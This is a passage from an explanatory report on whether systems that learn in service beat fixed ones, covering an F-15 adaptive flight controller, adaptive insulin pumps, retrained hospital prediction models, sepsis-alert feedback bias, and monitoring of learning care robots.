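| B, 0° | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| B, −2° | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| B, −4° | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation brought a clear improvement in only one case, and Pilot B's ratings were mostly worse with it. His two ratings of 7 came from a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections sustain the oscillation he is trying to stop. The pitch response did generally improve. In Pilot A's best case, the network cut the unwanted roll by about 30%, and he said the aircraft felt more like the undamaged one.

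In Pilot A's first row, he rated the frozen tail 5 on one day and 3 on a later day, both times without help from the network. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think the pilots had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. Without noticing, they had begun to push the stick diagonally, which cancelled some of the roll. Their adaptation left the software less to improve.

The researchers traced the rolling problem to one weight in the pitch network. This weight reduced unwanted pitching, as intended, but distorted the aircraft's response to roll commands. A second weight, in the roll network, could have corrected this with no apparent drawback, but it hardly changed because the error in roll stayed below the threshold that engineers had set to stop the network learning from small errors. A lower threshold would have let the network learn from this error, but it might also have made the system too sensitive.

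The final weights also depended on who was flying. Two aircraft with identical software and damage could end up handling differently because their pilots moved the stick differently in the first minute. Before approving such a system, an assessor would have to test it with many pilots as well as many kinds of damage.

### An F-15 made less stable

The network did better in another series of flights, in which engineers reversed the response of the small forward wings by increasing amounts, making the aircraft less and less stable in pitch. Bosworth measured the phase margin, which is how much extra lag a control loop can have before it becomes unstable, in degrees of a full cycle.

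| Setting of the forward wings | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | not flown |

With the mildest failure, adaptation made no difference. At −1.50 it raised the margin from 17.4° to 46.3°, which looks like a near-tripling of safety. But the adapted loop also reacted at a higher frequency, where the same delay takes up more of a cycle. The delay that the loop could tolerate is

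delay = phase margin in radians / frequency in radians per second

or 0.304 / 1.98 ≈ 0.15 seconds without adaptation and 0.808 / 3.91 ≈ 0.21 seconds with it. That is an improvement of about a third. A different measure shows a larger benefit. Without adaptation, the loop would have become unstable after losing about 18% of its gain. With adaptation it could have lost about 44%.

This is evidence from real flights that learning helped, but the baseline was the same controller without its network, tuned for normal conditions. The network worked mostly by raising the loop gain, so a fixed controller with a higher gain might have provided part of the benefit. Bosworth did not compare the network with a robust controller designed for all five settings.

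The test also showed that learning can go too far. When the pilot repeated one manoeuvre at −1.50, the network's weights kept changing and one reached its cap. The aircraft then followed the desired response more closely, but its margin against high-frequency oscillation shrank, and further learning could have set the structure vibrating. The network learned from errors in following commands and had no measurement of the stability margin, so it could not detect this loss.

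### An adaptive addition to a fixed controller

NASA took a more cautious approach for the Space Launch System, its heavy rocket. A fixed-gain controller steers the rocket, and an adaptive part adjusts how strongly that controller reacts. The adaptive part strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and weakens it when the rocket oscillates at undesirable frequencies. Weakening the response directly counters the kind of runaway oscillation that shook the X-15 apart.

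In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 that imitated the rocket's motion along more than 100 trajectories, some normal and some extreme. VanZwieten (2017) reports that in test cases the adaptive part made control significantly more robust without harming performance within the rocket's design range. If so, this is a better result than the F-15's network achieved with the frozen tail.

NASA concedes that if engineers knew everything about the vehicle and its surroundings, they could optimise a fixed controller before launch and would not need adaptation. To show that engineers lack this knowledge, it cites a review of launch vehicles from 1990 to 2002, which found that advanced guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction. This category is much wider than adaptive control and could include a better fixed controller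 or software that chooses a new route after an engine fails, so the figure is weak evidence for the value of learning in particular.

### Robots that adapt with frozen weights

For walking robots, the main alternative to in-service learning is a policy trained in many simulated conditions, whose network weights are then frozen. Some of these policies keep a memory of recent movement and others don't. Suppose a robot may have to carry up to 6 kg. A policy with no memory might push as if the load were always 3 kg, which is wrong by up to 3 × 9.8 ≈ 29 newtons, and rely on immediate feedback for the rest. A policy with memory can estimate the load from how the legs have recently moved and correct most of that error.

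In the 2021 RMA experiments, the four-legged robot that recovered its gait under a 5 kg load used the second version. This is evidence for adaptation, but not for updating weights in service. Weight updates could help only where this kind of inference fails, most likely in conditions outside the training range. Such failures occurred occasionally in the 2026 tests with heavy loads and nearly locked joints. But a robot that has begun to fall has less than a second to learn. It could learn from the fall and do better next time, but the maker could also retrain it overnight and test the result before putting it into service.

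Xiao and colleagues found something similar with a small car. They used real driving data to make its guard much safer before the tests, so the car did not have to keep learning while it drove. The choice of baseline also matters in Tomashevskiy's simulated traffic, where fixed limits already prevented most violations. Comparing the adaptive system with one that had no limits would have greatly overstated what adaptation added.

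### What a few flights can show

The F-15 trial with the frozen tail had two pilots and mostly one rating for each combination of pilot and failure. Pilot A's rating without adaptation improved by two points between his two attempts, more than any rating improved with the network. A trial this small cannot separate the software's effect from the pilot's practice. It is much better at revealing problems, because one rolling oscillation is enough to show that the network can cause them.

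Engineers also chose the failures, knew when they would occur and, in the tests of reduced stability, increased the severity step by step. Limits and safety monitors in the flight computers protected the aircraft throughout. Real damage happens without these precautions and may affect several systems at once, as when the X-15's electrical fault disturbed both the instruments and the controls.

The X-15's record shows that a run of flights without a fatality can prove little about safety. Its flights averaged about 12 minutes, so 65 of them amount to roughly 13 hours. The MH-96 completed 64 flights without a fatality before the accident. By the rule for failure-free tests, that supported only the claim that fewer than about one flight in 21 would end in a fatal accident.

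Researchers would need many more trials to find out whether learning recovers more damaged aircraft than a robust controller does. If the robust controller recovered 80% of them and the learning one 90%, an experiment would need about 200 trials of each to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can run that many in a simulator or with cheap drones, but not with crewed aircraft. They should also draw the failures from a list that the designers have not seen, and include undamaged flights to find out how often learning makes things worse.

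For airliners, the effect of learning on undamaged aircraft matters most, because nearly all flights are made without damage. If damage that defeats a robust controller occurs once in ten million flights, and learning saves half of those aircraft, it prevents one accident in 20 million flights. To prevent more accidents than it causes, learning must cause fewer than one accident in 20 million flights on undamaged aircraft. Demonstrating this by flying would take about 60 million flights without an accident caused by learning.

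A designer can shrink the problem by keeping the learner inactive until errors exceed anything a healthy aircraft produces, which was one purpose of the F-15's thresholds. If the learner then wakes by mistake on one healthy flight in 100,000, and one in 100 of those mistakes causes an accident, the harm is

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

or one accident in ten million flights. That is still twice the benefit, so the threshold would have to be stricter or the learner gentler. But airlines could measure the rate of false activations safely, by carrying the software on ordinary flights and recording when it would have taken over, without connecting it to the controls. About 300,000 flights with no false activation would support a claim of fewer than one in 100,000.

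The balance of risk and benefit is different for a drone over empty ground. Damage is more common, a crash may destroy only the drone, and an operator can accept losing several while finding out whether learning helps.

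## Does learning in service beat a fixed system? Evidence from patients

Only two pilots rated NASA's F-15 with the frozen tail surface. Insulin pumps that adapt to their users have produced far more data. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of these pumps, includes an analysis of almost 70,000 people who used one model. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Too much insulin can lower their blood glucose until they lose consciousness, and too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

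Another kind of evidence comes from hospital software that predicts which patients will need a bed or become seriously ill. Researchers can replay years of records to compare a frozen model with one they retrain.

### How a pump adapts to one patient

The Omnipod 5 is a disposable pump that the patient wears on the skin and replaces about every three days. A separate sensor sends it glucose readings. Every five minutes, the software predicts the patient's glucose 60 minutes ahead and increases, reduces or pauses the background flow of insulin (basal insulin), according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. The patient still asks for an extra dose at meals.

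A pump with fixed settings could do all of this without learning, including pausing insulin when it predicts low glucose. The Omnipod 5 learns the "adaptive basal rate", its estimate of how much background insulin the patient normally needs. It recalculates this rate at every Pod change from the patient's total daily insulin, giving more weight to recent Pods.

Suppose the learned daily total gives equal weight to the newest Pod and the previous average (the maker's real weights may differ). If a patient's need rises from 40 to 60 units a day and the pump delivers that amount, the learned total rises to 50 units after one Pod, 55 after two and 57.5 after three. This fits the description in *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, where adaptation generally settles after two or three Pod changes, or six to nine days. As a precaution, the algorithm is more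 tightly constrained during the first Pod, when it has only the settings entered by the patient and doctor.

Published accounts differ on how many days of past data the pump uses. A position statement by two diabetes societies, *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, gives six days. German and Austrian guidelines, *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, say the last 12 to 15 days have the most influence. Both could be describing the same calculation, because a fading average has no definite cutoff. In the example, the last two Pods have 75% of the weight and the last five have 97%.

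The software cannot learn to override several limits. The patient can set a glucose target only between 110 and 150 mg/dL, and the pump can deliver at most four times the adaptive basal rate. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* explains that if sensor data stop for more than 20 minutes, the pump uses the learned rate or the patient's programmed rate, whichever is lower. Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance documents, also describes an exercise setting that reduces insulin delivery and raises the target to 150 mg/dL.

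The cap can change, because the pump calculates it by multiplying a fixed number by a learned rate. If the learned rate rises from 1 unit an hour to 1.5, the most that the pump can deliver automatically rises from 4 units an hour to 6. A run of misleading days could therefore raise both the usual dose and the limit on it. The pump also restricts how high the learned rate can go, which puts an outer bound on the cap. A care robot needs the same kind of bound on its force limit.

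A limit that suits most patients can still be wrong for some. Doctors want pregnant women's fasting glucose below 95 mg/dL, but the pump's lowest target is 110, so turning off the automatic mode overnight may help. At birth, insulin needs also fall within hours, but an average over several Pods would take days to reflect the change. In two cases, the pump went back to its pre-pregnancy settings before the delivery, and neither woman had low glucose afterwards.

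The iLet, another self-adjusting pump, relies on learning even more. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report, explains that the pump starts from body weight alone and determines every dose itself. Patients announce their meals but don't count carbohydrates. Patients and doctors therefore have fewer settings to get wrong, but they also have less they can adjust if the pump has learned the wrong thing.

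### What the FDA requires of insulin controllers

In the United States, the FDA classifies these dosing algorithms as interoperable automated glycemic controllers, a device type it created in December 2019 for a product called Control-IQ. The type is in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Its extra requirements, known as special controls, appear in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022).

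The maker must supply clinical data from the kinds of patients and situations the controller is meant for. It must show that it has controlled every hazard it identified, that treatment stays safe when a connection fails, and that the controller handles data outside the specified range. The labelling must report how often severe low glucose and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study. The FDA may also require the maker to collect data after the product goes on sale.

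None of the special controls mentions learning or adaptation. This isn't necessarily a gap, because if the pumps in a clinical study adapt to their users, the results include any harm or benefit from the adaptation. The FDA can therefore judge the pump's learning rule without knowing what rate it will later learn for a particular patient. When the maker changes the algorithm itself, the agency can review it again. The FDA cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm under the same regulation in December 2025 (FDA, 2025).

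The record-keeping rule requires the controller to store at least its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, but not what it has learned. An investigator could find out that a pump delivered 5 units an hour at 3 a.m., but might have to work out the learned rate that allowed it.

### What the insulin trials compared

Researchers usually judge these pumps by time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The table gives results for the Omnipod 5 from *Closed-loop therapy*.

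| Study | Time in range without Omnipod 5 | Time in range with Omnipod 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial, adults | 44% (control group) | 61% |
| Single-group trial, children | 52% (before) | 68% |
| Single-group trial, adolescents and adults | 64% (before) | 74% |

The difference in the randomised trial was 17 percentage points, or about four more hours in range a day. In the single-group trials, participants may also have improved because they paid more attention to their diabetes. Their results barely changed during a further three months, when children spent 66% of the time in range and the older group 73%.

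Results from ordinary use are similar. Over 12 months, 47,740 adults spent a median of 66% of the time with glucose in range and 0.9% below it, or about 13 minutes a day. For 22,162 children and adolescents, the figures were 61% and 1.2%. There was no comparison group, but with so many users, it is unlikely that the pump works only under the close supervision of a trial.

*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* combines studies that compared the iLet pump with standard care over 13 weeks. Time in the target glucose range improved by 0.58 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average iLet user did better on this measure than about 72% of patients on standard care. Average glucose also improved, as did HbA1c, a blood test that reflects glucose over the past few months.

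Severe events are too rare for such trials to compare their rates well. After the main iLet trial, 90 of the 107 people in its standard-care group used the pump for 13 weeks. One adult had two episodes of severe low glucose on standard care and two more on the iLet. One child developed ketoacidosis on the iLet because the infusion set, which carries insulin into the body, had failed. A dosing algorithm cannot correct that kind of fault. The 90 people used the pump for only about 22 years in total (90 × 13 weeks), so one or two events either way are weak evidence about the risk.

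All these results are for the whole device. A patient who starts on the Omnipod 5 gets a new pump, a dose adjustment every five minutes, automatic pauses and a learned rate. The automatic adjustments could account for most of the four extra hours even if the learned rate contributed nothing.

To isolate the effect of learning, researchers would have to give every patient the same pump and let it update its basal rate for only half of them. Doctors would set the rate for the others and revise it at ordinary appointments. The result would depend heavily on the trial's length, because many adults' needs change little over 13 weeks, and a well-chosen fixed rate might do almost as well as an updated one in that time.

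The newly diagnosed young people whom Royston and colleagues followed would be a better test, because their needs rose quickly. If their average daily dose rose by 30 units in the first 15 months, it rose by two units each month. If a doctor revised the rate every three months, it would fall about six units a day short before each revision, while a pump that updates every three days would stay within about one unit. The five-minute adjustments would make up some of that shortfall, so the benefit of learning might be modest even for these patients. It would probably be larger for families who can't see a specialist every three months.

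### Hospital models that researchers retrain

The benefit of updating a hospital prediction model is easier to isolate, because researchers can run several versions on the same patients. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, using 409,307 visits to a children's emergency department in Perth, Australia. Their model estimates each child's chance of admission from what the nurse records on arrival. The sum of these chances is an estimate of how many beds the hospital will need, so ten children who each have a 30% chance of admission count as three beds.

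The researchers trained the model on the first year of data and simulated the next five years with different retraining schedules. The table shows the daily forecast's average error in beds. It also shows the AUROC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen child who was admitted higher than one who was sent home. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Retraining | Average daily bed error | AUROC |
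|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.73 | 0.844 |
| Yearly | 4.08 | 0.837 |
| Every three years | 5.86 | 0.843 |
| Never | 7.69 | 0.822 |

The fixed model's error rose from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day from the emergency department. Most of the increase came after early 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia. The model that the researchers retrained weekly had an error of only 1.8 beds in 2024.

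Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found much the same at a hospital for adults and children. Over six years, a fixed model was wrong by an average of 7.42 beds a day, and models retrained every three or six months by 4.0 to 4.5, with no significant difference between the two schedules. Retraining did not completely stop accuracy from declining, perhaps because each new version learned from all the earlier data, which gave recent changes little weight.

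This is good evidence against leaving a model unchanged for years, but weak evidence for letting one learn continuously. Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly, and a monthly schedule leaves time for a person to test each version before release. A change plan could cover such a schedule.

Even full retraining may be unnecessary. Recalibration keeps the model and corrects only its level of risk, in the simplest case by multiplying the odds:

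new odds = k × old odds

Suppose a model predicts that 10% of a group will die, but 20% do. The odds should have been 0.25, not 0.11, so the correction factor k is 2.25. For a patient whose predicted risk was 30%, the corrected odds are 0.43 × 2.25 ≈ 0.96, or a risk of about 49%. Patients stay in the same order of risk, so the AUROC does not change, and an assessor has only one new number to check.

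*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients hospitalized with COVID-19, found that updating reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk by about ten percentage points. The simplest recalibration worked almost as well as a fuller version. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* also found that frequent recalibration outperformed the other strategies it tested.

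More updating is not always better. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes work by Davis and colleagues on a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, they updated the model only when monitoring showed a need, retraining it once and recalibrating it twice. Its predictions matched the observed risk better than those of a model they retrained every year. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that learning triggered by detected drift also improved performance during the pandemic, in a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals.

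An update can also help patients on average while harming some of them. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026), a model for predicting admissions was given laboratory results as a new input. In one experiment, its alert list caught 38.4% of the patients who were later admitted, compared with 35.9% for a model retrained without the new input. But patients without laboratory results fell down the list, and the catch rate for Black patients was 3.9%, compared with 14.2% for the model retrained without the new input. Testing only the overall catch rate would have missed this harm. Reserving a share of the alerts for patients without results raised the rate for Black patients to 11.7% and kept almost all of the overall gain.

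### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the body's own organs, and quick treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model to warn hospitals about sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the same fixed formula. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that at one large academic hospital the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside evaluations.

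The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, can be tuned to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the first version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version did better at every site.

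Local tuning may not explain the improvement, because Epic had also changed the type of model and responded to criticism of its methods. All four health systems tuned the new version before using it, so the study cannot show how well it would have worked without tuning. As with the insulin pumps, the study compares whole products.

The study does show that hospitals can need very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold score of 14, while Emory Healthcare could use 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. Even with local thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

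Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. They trained it on about 250,000 visits from early 2023, then froze it and ran it on 198,494 visits in 2024 without showing anyone the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training. The researchers checked it every week for five and a half months and detected no drift. Training a model locally and then freezing it may therefore be enough for a while, though the fixed model in Perth also did well at first.

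### When successful treatment hides the risk

The bed forecasts in Perth were a favourable case for retraining, since nobody treated a child differently because of them. A sepsis alert is supposed to change what happens to the patient, which can corrupt the data used to train the next version.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without extra care. The alert prompts treatment that prevents this in 40 of the 60, so only 20 deteriorate. A new model trained on these records estimates the risk for such patients at 20%. If the hospital acts only on risks above 50%, the next 100 similar patients get no alert and 60 deteriorate. A model trained on those records estimates the true risk of 60% again, and the cycle repeats.

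Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed this problem mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They assumed that each version learns perfectly from the latest patients, which rules out poor data and bad training as causes. With repeated retraining, the score may swing between two values forever or settle on one, depending on how strongly staff respond to it.

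Settling sounds better, but it can also harm patients. Suppose staff give more care to patients with higher scores, so that

new score = 0.6 − ⅔ × old score

A score of 60% again reduces the observed risk to 20%. The next versions predict 47%, 29% and 41%, and the score eventually settles at 36%. At that point the model is perfectly accurate, because a score of 36% prompts just enough care for 36 patients in 100 to deteriorate. But when the score was 60%, only 20 did. Retraining has made the prediction match the outcome at the cost of 16 more patients. (If each extra point of score lowered the observed risk by more than a point, the score would never settle.)

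Monitoring can make matters worse. A program that compares predictions with outcomes would report that the original model overestimated the risk, because it predicted 60% and only 20% of patients deteriorated. If the change plan calls for retraining when accuracy falls, this report would trigger the retraining. For this reason, Liley and colleagues called an early FDA proposal to allow updates with performance monitoring "potentially seriously flawed".

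Patient records can also count a false alarm as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis partly on the basis of orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who has no infection. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates at the four health systems didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived. A model that learned from such records could assign higher risk to patients like those it had wrongly flagged.

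Scotland has faced the feedback problem with a national score that predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see the previous version's scores and might act on them, which would affect the data for its replacement.

Insulin pumps are less exposed to this problem. A pump records its own doses, so its software can take them into account. A hospital model may have no record that a nurse checked on a patient more often because of an alert. But a pump estimates a patient's needs from the insulin she received, so it may still underestimate them if she often forgets to ask for insulin at meals.

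### The cost of finding out the real risk

The cleanest remedy is a hold-out group, a random selection of patients for whom the hospital does not calculate the score. Their outcomes show the risk without the alert, and comparing them with other patients shows whether the alert helps. But the hold-out patients lose any benefit from the alert. In the example, 40 more patients would deteriorate for every 100 in the hold-out group who would otherwise have been flagged. With 100 such patients, the 95% margin of error on the 60% risk would be about ten percentage points either way. Reducing it to three points would take about 1,000 patients, 400 of whom would deteriorate when an alert could have prevented it.

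No hospital should do that with an alert it knows to be so effective. A hold-out group is much easier to justify when nobody knows whether an alert helps, which is often the case for a new model. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, regulatory and practical constraints can all restrict such groups. Wong and colleagues, for example, would have liked to test both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

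Developers could also include the treatment in the model and estimate what would have happened without it, but they would need to know who received which treatment and when. Even with a complete record, their estimates can be wrong, because doctors treat the patients they worry about most, and those patients may do worse despite the treatment.

Developers can also keep using records from before the first alert. The alerts haven't affected these records, but the records get older every year. Liley and colleagues point out that when an old model's predictions stop matching the outcomes, it is difficult to tell whether the patients have changed or the treatment is working. Their third suggestion is to keep the score fixed and adjust the treatment that follows from it, but software that specifies treatment may come under medical device rules.

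Experts can estimate the missing outcomes. When doctors withdraw life support from an unconscious patient after a cardiac arrest, for example, nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) trained models on specialists' judgments of what would have happened in such uncertain cases. Models that agreed better with the specialists were generally less accurate for patients whose outcomes were known. The specialists may also have been wrong, and if they were too pessimistic, a model trained on their judgments could lead doctors to withdraw treatment too early.

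For scans, some developers use a language model to extract the diagnosis from the radiologist's report and compare it with the prediction. This avoids part of the feedback problem, since later treatment cannot change what the scan showed. But the language model can misread a report, so someone has to check its answers too.

### Robots that touch the patient

A rehabilitation robot that helps a stroke patient lift her arm could learn much as an insulin pump does. It would work with the same person many times and measure both its own force and the result of each lift immediately. If the robot supplied 30% of the force last week and she now needs only 20%, it could reduce its help within limits set by a physiotherapist. It would have to subtract its own contribution, or it might count a lift it did for her as a sign of recovery.

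Learning would be harder for a surgical robot. It may operate on a patient only once, so it would have to apply what it learned on one patient to the next. Some complications appear days later, after surgeons and nurses have made many other decisions. If a surgeon steers the instruments throughout, the surgeon can adapt to the patient's anatomy while the robot's software stays fixed.

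## Who would notice a learned fault, and who answers for it?

A rehabilitation robot that learns how much help a stroke patient needs could also learn to pull her arm too far. Its maker may be in another country, and her physiotherapist may see it at work for only an hour a month. Someone has to notice the fault, and if it injures her first, someone has to compensate her. Noticing the fault and deciding who should pay are both harder when one machine developed it in use than when every copy left the factory with it.

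### Ways to watch a system in use

The simplest monitor compares the data a system receives with its training data. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), which combines a literature review with expert interviews, lists continuous checks of inputs and outputs among the evidence that AI in aircraft will need. If developers trained a walking robot in homes with bare floors and its camera shows thick carpet, an input monitor can raise an alarm before anyone trips.

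An input monitor can't detect a change in what the inputs mean. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish a change in the mix of inputs (covariate shift) from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes (concept drift). In a case of concept drift, a woman on a new drug may walk exactly as before but be much more likely to faint.

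The monitor would also miss a fault the robot has learned, because the carpet and her walk look normal and only the robot's response is different. To catch this, the maker could run the approved version in the background on the same sensor data and record how often the two versions would act differently. But a robot that has learned something useful also differs from the original, so a person still has to judge the change.

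Outcome monitoring compares a system's predictions or actions with what happened. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single patient proves the device wrong, because some patients with an 80% chance of disease will be healthy. The error is obvious across the group, because if the 80% figure were right, between 72 and 88 patients would nearly always be sick. Smaller errors take longer to find. If the true figure were 75%, a hospital would need about 420 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Outcome monitoring also misses any harm that nobody records, and in hospitals, an alert that helps staff prevent the predicted harm can make an accurate model look wrong.

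Incident reports depend on someone noticing a problem and taking the trouble to report it. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who find a triage program useless may just ignore it. A frail woman whose robot grips her too hard may assume it is meant to.

Finally, the maker can revise the safety case as operating data come in. If the case claims fewer than one fall per 1,000 walks and users report five in the first 1,000, the maker has to change the robot or restrict where it may work. This tests only the claims already in the safety case. For example, nobody will count reminders unless the case lists "the robot stops giving reminders" as a hazard. The aviation review found that practical guidance for the operating phase is still vague or leaves the work to developers and operators, who have an interest in reading their own data favourably.

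### Fifty care robots

Imagine fifty care robots that each cause one incident, such as a bruise, per 1,000 days. Together they cause one every 20 days. Then the rate doubles, and the maker has to tell this apart from a run of bad luck. If incidents are independent and a period normally has m of them on average, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!

The maker wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling (this chance is called the power of the test). It needs a period in which about nine incidents would normally occur. If it raises the alarm at 15 incidents, it will do so by chance about 4% of the time when nothing has changed, and about 79% of the time when the expected number has risen to 18. For N robots that share a record, the period is

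T = 9 / (N × 1/1,000) = 9,000 / N days

Detecting a learned fault takes 180 days with fifty robots that run the same policy, but 9,000 days, or about 25 years, with a single robot that has learned on its own. That is probably longer than the robot will work or its user will live. Even with the fleet, about nine extra people are hurt before the fault is detected.

Pooling the records doesn't help if only one robot has learned the fault. Doubling that robot's incident rate raises the expected number of incidents across the fleet over 180 days from 9 to 9.18, which nobody would notice. The maker could instead investigate any robot that has two incidents in that time. But a robot's incident rate would have to be about 17 times normal for it to have an 80% chance of reaching two. There is also a roughly even chance that at least one of fifty robots without the fault will reach two by bad luck.

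Local learning therefore removes much of the evidence that a large fleet would otherwise provide. A maker can recover some of it by counting events that are more frequent than injuries, such as overrides by a run-time guard. If the guard normally overrides each robot once every ten days, a single robot will produce nine overrides in only 90 days. This works as long as overrides and injuries rise together. But a robot that learned to grip just below the guard's limit would trigger fewer overrides and cause more bruises.

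### Keeping separate robots comparable

One remedy is to limit how far the copies may differ. Each robot could choose among five walking styles that the maker has tested, instead of learning freely. If ten of the fifty robots used each style, the maker could detect a doubling for one style in 900 days, which is still slow but much better than 25 years.

A limit on the effect of learning can also make pooled records useful for judging individual robots. Nine incidents in 9,000 robot-days support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the fleet averages fewer than about 1.75 incidents per 1,000 robot-days. If tests before approval showed that no permitted setting makes a robot more than 1.5 times as dangerous as the fleet average, each robot's rate would be below about 2.6. Without such a limit, 180 incident-free days in one home show only that the robot's rate there is below about 17 per 1,000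 days. The factor of 1.5 is hard to establish because it must hold for settings that no robot has yet learned.

Staged release means giving a new version to a few users first. Five robots that run it for 60 days would normally have 0.3 incidents in total, so this stage would reliably reveal only a tenfold rise. The main benefit of staging is that a bad version reaches five homes instead of fifty. It suits central retraining, which produces a new version that can be held back. A robot that learns in one home has no release to stage, though its maker could require a check before the robot uses what it learned that day.

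Rollback means returning to an earlier version. A maker that distributes one version to everyone needs to keep only a few old ones, but a robot that learns alone needs its own history. If the learned part takes up 10 megabytes and the robot saves it every night, ten years of copies come to about 37 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Choosing the right copy is harder, because the robot may have learned the fault months before anyone noticed it. The person may also have changed since the copy was saved. A setting from last spring might support a woman's weight badly now that she is weaker, so the safest choice may be the original version with limits that a physiotherapist has just checked.

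The FAA has mentioned recurrent certification for learning systems, and something similar could work for care robots. A technician could visit once a year and give each robot a standard test. This finds faults much faster than waiting for injuries, because the technician can repeat the difficult situations. If a robot has learned to mishandle one door sill crossing in 50, 150 crossings have a 95% chance of revealing it. To catch a fault that appears only in the user's home, the test would have to take place there or include copies of the home's awkward spots. A robot that learned something dangerous the day after the visit could keep doing it for a year.

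### Reports and recalls of medical AI

Medicine has the largest public record of problems with AI products. In the United States, makers, importers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices, and the FDA collects the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports from 2010 through 2023 with a sample of 823 AI devices. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). These counts don't show that the two products are the worst, because the database does not record how often people use each device, and the two makers may have been more diligent about reporting.

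Many reports lacked basic facts. The table compares the AI devices with medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

An investigator who suspects that a model works badly at one hospital needs the location, and one who suspects a recent update needs the date. None of these four fields identifies the model version, which would be the most useful fact for a system that changes. For a device that learns locally, the investigator would also need the settings it had learned by that day. Under the rules for insulin controllers, a log can satisfy the FDA without containing those settings.

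The cause was often unclear too. In one case, software that assesses blood flow to the heart gave a negative result for a patient who later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The maker reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst. Both deaths in the sample also appeared unrelated to the device. But a monitoring system that twice failed to send emergency alerts to the right people has only those two reports, although the same failure could kill someone.

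Babic and colleagues suggest that makers also report every three months on significant changes to training data and to the conditions in which people use a device. These reports would reveal some drift that causes no obvious harm. For devices that learn at each site, the reports would have to cover every site or at least the most extreme ones.

Recalls are the next safeguard. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The researchers also searched MAUDE and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. They found no sign of trouble in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, about half. Some makers may have discovered the fault themselves, and a search by name can miss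 reports.

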